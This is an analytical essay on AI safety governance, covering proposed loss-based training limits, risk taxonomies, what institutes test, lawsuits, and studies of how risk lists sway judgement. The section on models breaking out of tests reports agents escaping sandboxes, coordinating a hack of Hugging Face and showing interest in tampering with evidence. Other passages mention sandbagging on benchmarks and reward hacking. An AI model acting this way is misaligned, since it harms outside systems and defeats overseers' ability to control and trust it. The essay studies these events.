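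In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models and argued that developers should use loss in shared safety standards. As quoted by Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he expected new and transformative abilities as models reached a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know what they would be. He proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

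OpenAI's figures made the proposal look urgent. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.90 to 0.69 would take more than nine years at the old rate and about 16 months at the new one. OpenAI measured the losses on a small set of its own code, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but considers it possible.

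A loss of 0.70 is easy to measure, but nobody knows which dangers come with it. Most capability thresholds have the opposite weakness, because they describe a danger, such as "significantly helps a novice make a weapon", that people disagree about how to measure.

Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120, but one divides it into 130 tokens and the other into 170. Their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing losses per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to a fixed limit. Developers could avoid this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, but they would also have to agree on a text that none of them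 had used in training.

### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But he argued that pretraining loss alone would be a poor limit, because it does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning.

Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale of ability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

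| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but their scores differ by 22 points. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss, but score 130, 133 and 140. If developers had agreed on a loss limit of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A regulator who watched only loss would have missed most of the company's progress in that time.

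Kaplan's other objections concern what companies would do once the limit existed. One is that they could cheat. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan thinks a developer could adjust its training so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable. The developer could then stay within the limit while giving up almost nothing.

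A company could also obey the limit honestly and still defeat its purpose. If its next pretrained model would cross the limit, the company could stop pretraining just short of it and use the remaining computing power for reinforcement learning, which worked well for OpenAI between GPT-4o and o3. The model's abilities would grow while the loss stayed the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the company could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

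A limit on pretraining alone might make models more dangerous as well as harder to track, because it would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to go wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for getting a high score in a way its developers did not intend. According to the Chinese report, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

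### Would the limit undermine its own measure?

If companies responded as Kaplan expects, the limit on loss would be counterperformative, because it would make loss a worse description of a model's capability. The examples in his reply do not show this yet, since OpenAI turned to reinforcement learning to improve its models, well before anyone proposed such a limit. The figures show that companies have an easy way around the limit, but not that the limit would make them use it more.

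Showing that would require figures from before and after developers adopted a limit. If the limit was counterperformative, those developers should shift computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and their capability scores should rise faster at any given loss. Developers that had not adopted the limit should change less. Companies would have to publish more than they usually do to allow this comparison. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides some of the necessary data, since it covers how the company divides its computing power, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents.

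Kaplan's argument is also stronger against a limit on loss alone than against Pachocki's proposal, which included "other measurements". Faisal reports that Kaplan would have developers track a capability score measured after all training, the results of tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. This looks like a version of Pachocki's plan with the other measurements specified.

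Developers could also distort Kaplan's measures. A developer close to a limit on capability scores would have a reason to test its model less thoroughly, or to train it to do worse on the benchmarks in the index. For the acceleration measure, METR's estimates for a single company ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 after 11 weeks of unusually good access, so a company that disliked one estimate could find a respectable analysis that gave another. Using several measures together would make evasion harder, because a trick that raises the loss may leave the capability score unchanged.

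Anthropic's forecast could also prompt caution that makes it less accurate, which safety advocates would welcome. In late November the company delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement, according to Faisal. If such delays slow progress, the doubling that Anthropic expected may come later or not at all. But six weeks is probably too short to have much effect, and researchers can keep working on methods during the delay.

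### From company policy to legislation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to cover this risk as well. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for legislation: requirements to assess risks, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. Under one of his proposals, as Faisal describes it, developers who train a new internal model that advances the frontier would wait a set number of days after training before using it for AI research. Legislators would have to define the end of training carefully, because developers can keep improving a model with reinforcement learning for a long time.

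The draft bill that Politico obtained in October did not include the speed limits and left out automated research, as the state laws do. If Congress adopted such limits, it would be taking up that category from the developers' frameworks.

Even that would not show that Anthropic was the only cause, because METR and other outside researchers had been warning about the same risk. The influence of one of Amodei's earlier ideas is similarly hard to establish. In September he proposed embedded evaluators with access much like an employee's, and he notes that the White House accord on "Super Intelligence" then advocated similar steps. The accord came 17 days after his essay, which is consistent with influence, but Anthropic was also one of the companies that signed it, and outside auditing was already a familiar idea.

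A legislature that adopts one of the developers' measures must also keep it up to date. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California, New York and Illinois all use 10<sup>26</sup> as the threshold for a frontier model. Anthropic remains a frontier developer if it has trained one model above that threshold, but some of its most capable releases might escape the duties that apply to each new frontier model. This could happen without any evasion by the company, because its training methods became more efficient while the legal threshold stayed the same.

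## Which threats get attention and which have no category

Research papers, official tests and lawsuits are better evidence of which threats people work on than the lists of dangers in laws and frameworks. If developers' categories direct that work, it should concentrate on threats that have a capability threshold, and it should shift when a developer adds or drops a threshold. Concentration alone is weak evidence, because weapons and cyberattacks would attract attention even if developers had no categories for them.

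### A longer list of risks

A much longer list helps to show what the developers leave out. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They began with 17,288 records from academic databases, preprint sites, citations and experts. Software that learned from their choices ranked the records by likely relevance, and they stopped after screening 7,945, when relevant ones had become very rare. This screening produced 43 documents, and experts later suggested the other 31. The latest nine documents added about 200 risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). Each document had to offer a general classification of AI risks, so a paper only about engineered viruses or biased hiring would not qualify.

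The researchers started with a 2022 taxonomy, whose first author worked at DeepMind, to sort the risks. It had six broad areas, including discrimination, misinformation and malicious use. Many risks did not fit, especially those involving unsafe AI systems, attacks on AI systems, and competition between developers. The researchers revised the taxonomy into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and they could place 1,506 of the risks in it.

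The table shows how many documents cover each domain, and which domains contain a threshold from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

| Domain | Share of documents | Share of all risks | Thresholds in the three main frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | 26% | Automated AI research; misaligned AI |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 77% | 19% | None |
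| Malicious actors and misuse | 73% | 16% | Weapons; cyberattack; manipulation (Google DeepMind only) |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | 14% | None |
| Privacy and security | 67% | 13% | None |
| Human-computer interaction, such as overreliance on AI | 52% | 7% | None |
| Misinformation | 47% | 5% | None |

The developers' thresholds fall into two of the seven domains and perhaps three or four of the 24 subdomains, depending on how one classifies manipulation. Unfair discrimination is the most common subdomain, appearing in 63% of the documents, but no framework has a threshold for it. Weapons and cyberattacks, which the developers' thresholds do cover, share a subdomain that appears in 60%.

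These percentages do not show which risks deserve the most effort. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or how severe each risk is, and a document that gives discrimination one line counts as much as one that gives it a chapter. A single reviewer coded each risk, and nobody has yet checked whether outsiders would code them the same way.

The repository is also not independent of the developers. It builds on the DeepMind taxonomy, and its subdomain for dangerous capabilities closely follows a list that Shevlane and colleagues published in May 2023, when more than half of them worked for developers.

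This overlap does provide some evidence about influence, because DeepMind researchers led two very different lists. The broad one, *Ethical and social risks of harm from language models*, came out in 2021, covers 13 of the 24 subdomains, and had 1,106 citations by November 2025. Shevlane and colleagues' later list covers two subdomains and had 173 citations. The broad list gathered about three times as many citations a year, yet governments' recent lists look much more like the narrow one. Governments evidently did not adopt whatever a developer's researchers wrote. The narrow list had the advantage of being tied to tests that could delay a release, and it also suited officials who already worried about national security.

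### What companies and universities study

Published research gives a rough measure of effort. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, and 1,178 of them concerned safety or reliability.

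The researchers then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with problems that arise once people use a product, such as "hospital", "misinformation" and "addictive". They divided the credit for joint papers, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received half a paper. Counted this way, the companies had 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578.

| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
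|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Influence on behaviour, including persuasion | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, hiring and other commercial uses | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

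Companies published least on copyright, commercial uses and influence on behaviour. No paper on behaviour from either group dealt with addiction or with users who form relationships with a chatbot. Strauss and colleagues conclude that the companies severely neglect such risks.

Universities also neglected most of these subjects. The eight topics made up about 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Companies devoted a much smaller share of their papers than universities did to medicine and misinformation, but twice the share to accuracy, perhaps because a chatbot that makes things up is harder to sell. Only part of this pattern seems to result from risk categories.

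The keyword search could also miss relevant papers that use different words, and it excludes work that companies do not publish. The table combines five years of papers, so it cannot show whether companies changed direction after the first safety frameworks appeared in 2023.

Other results in the study do point to a change. Companies increasingly concentrated their research on testing models and on alignment (making models act as intended), and gave less attention to bias. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts great weight on existential risk. They say this philosophy spread from the companies to some university centres. If so, the same beliefs may have produced both the shift in research and the frameworks, in which case removing the frameworks would not have brought the bias research back.

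Outsiders also lack the data to study risks that developers' categories leave out. Companies hold the records of how people use their models, and they have a reason to withhold them because the records could help someone sue them. It is therefore much harder for a researcher to find out whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier than whether it can write an exploit, which anyone with access to the model can test.

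### What two public institutes test

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to study misuse, loss of control, the security of AI systems and effects on society. Its first public test results, in May 2024, covered hacking, chemistry and biology, AI agents, and how easily users could get round a model's safeguards, but not effects on society.

In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This moved the institute's remit closer to the developers' frameworks on bias but further from them on crime, since none of the three main frameworks has a threshold for fraud or child sexual abuse.

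In late 2024, the British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

| Subject of the joint tests | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Yes | Yes |
| Hacking | Yes | Yes |
| Software and AI development | Yes | Yes |
| Strength of safeguards | Yes | No |
| Persuasion | No | No |
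| Discrimination or privacy | No | No |

The first three subjects closely match the three Tracked Categories that OpenAI adopted the following April. But OpenAI's framework at the time of the tests also tracked persuasion, which the institutes did not test o1 for, so they were evidently not just following the company's list. Still, the institutes depended on the companies for access to unreleased models, which gave them a reason to choose tests that developers would accept.

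Persuasion is a better test of whether official attention simply follows OpenAI's list, because OpenAI dropped it from its framework in April 2025 although models had not become less persuasive. In December 2025, researchers from the British institute and several universities published an experiment in *Science* in which almost 77,000 people discussed political questions with 19 language models. Neither OpenAI's change nor the institute's new name stopped this work. The researchers had probably planned the experiment before OpenAI's decision, though, so it is weak evidence of what the institute began afterwards.

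The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that already had a broad list of AI risks. Slattery and colleagues find that a 2024 NIST document covers ten of their 24 subdomains, including discrimination, privacy, overreliance on AI and environmental harm. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A month later, in its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its main guide to AI risk.

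So American officials had the broader categories and chose to drop some of them. The developers' frameworks may have made a short list of security risks look respectable, but they do not explain why the administration objected to the word "misinformation", and political preferences are a much better explanation.

The center has also tested for things that no developer's framework mentions. When it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, it measured their hacking ability and resistance to misuse. It also measured how often they repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, a category that came from rivalry with China.

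In 2026, American attention focused more on hacking. The White House's June executive order includes a voluntary scheme that gives officials early access to models to look for cybersecurity threats, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*. The order also directs agencies to develop cybersecurity standards and evaluation frameworks for advanced AI.

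Anthropic helped cause this alarm, though perhaps not through its safety framework. It had revealed that its model Claude Mythos was very good at finding flaws in existing software, which could help criminals break into sensitive systems. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the disclosure as a challenge to the administration's earlier approach. Experts soon realised that other companies had similar models or would have them before long. Anthropic's framework has no separate threshold for cyberattack, so its thresholds cannot explain the alarm. Officials were responding to what the model could do, although they learned about it from Anthropic.

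### Harms that reach court without a threshold

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed in October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their complaints say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases assisted with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. The courts have not yet ruled on these claims, and OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users.

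Such suits began earlier and extend beyond OpenAI. Strauss and colleagues report that by spring 2025, Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented personalities, faced claims that its "addictive-by-design" bots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. AI developers were also defending nearly 30 copyright suits. None of the three main safety frameworks has a threshold for emotional dependence, suicide or copyright.

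In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Most of them may have been in distress before they opened ChatGPT, and the figure does not measure how many the chatbot helped or harmed. If ChatGPT made things gravely worse for one in 200 of them, that would be 6,000 people, which is within the range of OpenAI's definition of severe harm (death or grave injury to thousands).

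OpenAI would still be unlikely to set a threshold for AI that encourages suicide. One of its five criteria for a Tracked Category requires an outcome that nobody could reach without advanced AI, and people have always been able to encourage someone to commit suicide. California's SB 53 would exclude these cases because it counts deaths and injuries from a single incident, so harm to six thousand people in separate conversations would not amount to one catastrophe. Both definitions leave out this harm, even if neither the company nor the legislature thought it was small.

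The definition did not necessarily cause neglect. After deaths and lawsuits drew attention to the problem, OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models, though it did not create a threshold for them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that state legislatures have also written laws specifically about chatbots and automated decisions. A harm can therefore lead to tests, laws and attention from prosecutors without appearing in a safety framework, but there is then no stated point at which the company must add safeguards or delay a release.

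### The case for a separate list

There are good reasons to treat catastrophic risks separately. Agencies and courts already enforce laws on discrimination, privacy and misleading advertising. A person who loses a job to a biased hiring system, for example, can sue. But courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm, which is little use against an engineered pandemic that could kill millions. When compensation afterwards would be impossible, it makes sense to require special precautions before a model is released.

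A short list also helps testers, because an institute with a limited number of biologists and security experts may achieve more by testing a few dangers well than by covering all 24 subdomains badly. The British government already had broader lists when it narrowed its institute's remit. Two of its 2023 documents cover eight and twelve of the repository's subdomains, and both include discrimination. Officials knew about the wider risks and may reasonably have expected other regulators to deal with them.

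This defence depends on how well the other laws work. In its prospectus for investors, Anthropic warned that legal claims over its chatbots could be "significant and unpredictable", partly because nobody is sure which laws apply. Duball notes that without concrete rules it is hard to tell whether a model's developer or the business using it is liable. The safety framework may leave someone harmed by a chatbot to rely on ordinary law, even though a lawyer cannot say what that law requires. That would be a reason to improve liability law, but not necessarily to add another capability threshold.

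### When models broke out of their tests

The White House accord's promise against unintended hacking suggests that incidents can set priorities too. Mascellino writes that before the companies signed the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

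The best-known case is the break-in at Hugging Face that also slowed OpenAI's work on Astra. According to a Reuters report summarised by the campaign site *Do not accept*, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other or the internet. They set up their own message board, and around 700 joined an attack that got their code running on Hugging Face's servers. About one in five showed interest in tampering with the evidence. In August, METR published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour.

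This is good evidence for the common-cause explanation. None of the three main frameworks has a threshold for models that break into outside systems during a test. OpenAI's Research Categories and Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI come closest. Researchers had warned for many years that AI might escape human control, but the incidents turned that general worry into a specific promise. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote the computer scientist Robin Jia, who cited the hacking incidents when he questioned whether the companies could police themselves. They also report that the United States and China had agreed a week earlier to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents.

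Even so, the incidents were partly connected to the developers' categories. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and cybersecurity is one of the company's three Tracked Categories. Companies give models hacking exercises partly because their frameworks call for measuring hacking ability. Those exercises give a model chances to break into the wrong system, and the records let investigators work out what happened. Nobody runs a comparable exercise in which a chatbot gradually makes a real teenager dependent on it, and doing so would be unethical. The categories therefore affect both which incidents people discover and how they respond.

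The break-in also had an identifiable victim. Hugging Face could say that someone had entered its systems, whereas a person unfairly rejected by an AI hiring tool may never find out. Duball reports that OpenAI now faces a class action over the attack under a law against computer fraud, which is an old offence. The plaintiffs also cite a risk category from a recent AI law, California's SB 53, to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

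In December the six companies agreed to deadlines for carrying out the accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each must form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its technical controls by the end of January 2027. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The accord calls for audits of the controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, and it names cyber, biological and chemical threats. Unless a company asks for more, its auditor will have little reason to examine whether its chatbot gives dangerous advice to a suicidal user.

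## Experiments and surveys on public and expert judgement

A list of risks may change how large each danger seems, even to people who are free to look beyond the list. Psychologists began testing this in the 1970s with a list of reasons a car might not start.

### Causes missing from a list

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, with a branch for each kind of cause. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when branches are missing, and found them "quite insensitive" to the omissions (*Fault Trees*, reprinted in 2012). *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the experiment's instructions and figures.

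In one experiment, college students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car would not start and estimated how many of the delays each cause accounted for. One group saw six causes plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the six, plus "all other problems". The instructions told students that the named causes probably did not cover every possibility, so those with a shortened list should have counted delays from the missing causes under "all other problems".

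| Cause | Full list (93 students) | First shortened list (29 students) | Second shortened list (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | Removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | Removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | Removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | Removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | Removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | Removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
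| "Other" if students had allowed for the missing causes | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The first shortened list left out causes that the full-list group blamed for 39% of the failures. Students who saw it added only about 6 percentage points to "other" and spread the rest over the causes that remained on the list. They blamed the battery for 43% of failures, compared with 26% in the full-list group, although they had no extra information about batteries. In a second study, people who saw a shortened list also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start.

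The researchers then tried the first shortened list on professional mechanics averaging about 15 years of experience. The mechanics put 21.5% under "other", but needed to put 44.1% there to be consistent with mechanics who saw the full list. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as the students. That may be a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing share to "other" and the students about a sixth. But the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 members, so the difference could be due to chance. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not fully allow for what was missing.

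Someone who read OpenAI's three Tracked Categories and responded as the students did would overestimate the share of total danger from those three and give too little weight to risks outside the list, such as discrimination or emotional dependence on chatbots. Legislators are somewhat better protected than the students were, because advocacy groups tell them what a list leaves out. Trusting a list may also be partly sensible, since a student could have assumed that the researchers had named the most common causes, and a legislator could reasonably assume that a company knows which of its products' dangers are worst.

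### Splitting one category into several

How a list is divided also affects people's judgements, even when nothing is missing from it. In the fault-tree experiments, people gave a cause more weight when the researchers split it into two branches. The original explanation was that a more detailed description brings more examples to mind.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that this explanation is incomplete. In one of their experiments, summarised by Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) in *Experimental Business Research Volume III*, people judged how likely business schools were to come top of a magazine's next ranking. Reminding people that "a school other than Wharton" could mean Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg or Stanford did not make them think it more likely, but asking them to give each of those schools its own probability did raise the total.

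Fox and Clemen propose that people start by giving every category equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. They tested this on business students who had studied probability. The students estimated the year-end values of two stock indexes, the NASDAQ and the Jakarta index, which most of them knew nothing about. The range "4,000 or below" was one of four categories for one index, but was split into three of the four categories for the other. Fox and Clemen randomly assigned the two lists to the indexes using the last digit of each student's telephone number.

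For Jakarta, the median probability of finishing at 4,000 or below was 25% when that range was one category and 75% when it was split into three, exactly what dividing probability equally among the categories would give. For the NASDAQ, the corresponding figures were 25% and 50%, so knowing something about the subject halved the effect.

Specialists in decision analysis did better, but the way the categories were divided still influenced their estimates. Fox and Clemen asked members of the field's society how likely its membership was to fall within each of five size ranges in five years. The median probability they gave for more than 1,000 members was 12% when one of the five ranges covered that outcome and 27% when four did.

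A related 2003 experiment showed that rewording a question could make people think of either two possibilities or seven. In *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, Espinosa (2025) reviews a large replication in which Ding and Feldman tested 603 Americans. They found the effect in most of the scenarios, but it was usually weaker than in the original, and two of the eleven estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The bias is probably real but smaller than the early studies suggested.

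An invented example shows how this could work with AI. Suppose an official privately thinks that weapons account for 20% of the danger from AI, cyberattack for 30%, discrimination for 30% and everything else for 20%. Suppose the official's stated answer falls halfway between this belief and an equal share for each category, roughly as far as the students' NASDAQ answers moved. Someone then divides "weapons" into biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which increases the number of categories from four to six.

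| Category | Private belief | Stated share with four categories | Stated share after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons (all kinds together) | 20% | 22.5% | 35% |
| Cyberattack | 30% | 27.5% | 23.3% |
| Discrimination | 30% | 27.5% | 23.3% |
| Everything else | 20% | 22.5% | 18.3% |

Weapons move from joint last to first, although the official has learned nothing new. For someone as careful as the decision analysts, whose answers moved about a quarter of the way towards equal shares, weapons' share would rise from about 21% to 28%.

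Real lists of AI risks differ this much. Google DeepMind treats all CBRN weapons as one category, while *AIR 2024* divides privacy violations into 72 types. Someone who judged the size of a problem by its number of entries would worry mainly about weapons after reading one list and about privacy after reading another. But Fox and Clemen did not test AI risks, and officials rarely have to assign percentages. The bias is most likely to matter when officials do something similar, such as dividing a budget or a team of inspectors among a list's headings.

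### What ranked levels conceal

Many organisations sort risks with a matrix, a grid that combines ratings for likelihood and severity into a level such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. A matrix can give the same level to risks of very different sizes, and even rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

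A simple matrix can show both faults. Suppose a government calls a risk likely if its probability is at least 10%, and severe if it would kill at least 1,000 people. A risk is red if it is both likely and severe, amber if it is only one of these, and green if it is neither. The figures below are invented.

| Risk | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
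| A | 9% | 900 | 81 | Green |
| B | 1% | 1,100 | 11 | Amber |
| C | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | Amber |

Risk B gets a higher level than risk A, though its expected death toll is about a seventh as large. It also gets the same level as risk C, which is about 900 times worse.

Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when more likely risks tend to be less severe. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters, who rated 18 risks. Both groups thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, were much less likely than economic or ethical risks, but much more damaging. These ratings broadly fit the pattern Cox described, so a government that put them into a coarse matrix could easily rank the risks in the wrong order.

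The developers' levels rate what a model can do and mostly leave out how likely anyone is to do harm with it, so they are not risk matrices and avoid some of Cox's errors. But they still group together models with very different capabilities. OpenAI's "High" level for biology covers both a model that only just gives novices meaningful help and one that falls just short of "Critical". A legislator told only that both models are "High" cannot tell them apart. Cox also points out that rating the severity of an uncertain outcome requires judgement, so different users may rate the same risk in opposite ways. Anthropic and METR had a similar difficulty deciding whether AI research had doubled in speed.

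Better design helps people read a risk matrix, but they still make many mistakes. The Winton Centre at Cambridge gave members of the public a matrix that experts had designed to be easy to read, with cells that grow as the risk increases, and asked them which of two risks was worse. The British government used a matrix of this shape in its 2020 register of national risks. According to the Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, participants answered 11 out of 18 questions correctly, or 61%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

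### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics of the developers' frameworks often say that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

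The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about AI catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Those harms, such as bias and job losses, remained the greater concern in every group.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, that a person has a fixed capacity for worry. It is weaker evidence about governments, whose budgets are fixed. An institute that spends its money on biologists has less left for employment lawyers, even if voters are very worried about both engineered viruses and unfair hiring software. The participants also read a few headlines in one sitting, which is quite different from years of exposure to speeches, hearings and company announcements.

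A long discussion of AI risk can change opinions more than a brief one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion about existential risk. Before the event, the audience's median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI, if companies develop it unimpeded, was 50%. Afterwards it was 70%, and 96% of those who answered agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who had known least about the subject changed their estimates most. But people who choose to attend such a talk are not typical, as the initial median of 50% suggests. Surveying a second audience before and after a talk on another subject would have helped to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

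Convincing people that a risk is likely is also different from getting them to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans on which messages about AI would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly selected messages and asked for the most and least compelling.

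Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who want to mobilise the public, and they chose the wording of the messages. Their result is still fairly credible, because they regard extinction as a real danger and had no obvious reason to want that message to fail. A more serious limitation is that the method only ranks messages against one another, so one theme has to come last even if all six work well. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message could spoil its result. A single line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and without it people chose the mental health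 messages as best and worst about equally often.

Of the six themes, only weapons has a clear counterpart among the developers' main thresholds. This test suggests that a campaign based on the developers' list would do rather poorly at alarming the American public.

### Labels on chatbots

Labels shown to users are more like developers' capability levels, since both attach a short official description to an AI system. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. The researchers asked 2,610 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

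About a quarter of the participants saw no label. The others saw a banner throughout the conversation. In one version, they read only that the chatbot was AI and not human. Another added that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third also warned that this harms relationships and well-being. Afterwards everyone rated the chatbot and said how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologise or otherwise repair the damage.

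The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two stronger labels lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their opinion of its objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. These changes are small, as a fall of 0.18 would put the average person who saw a label at about the 43rd percentile of those who did not. The labels did not reliably make people less sure that they had been right or more willing to make peace.

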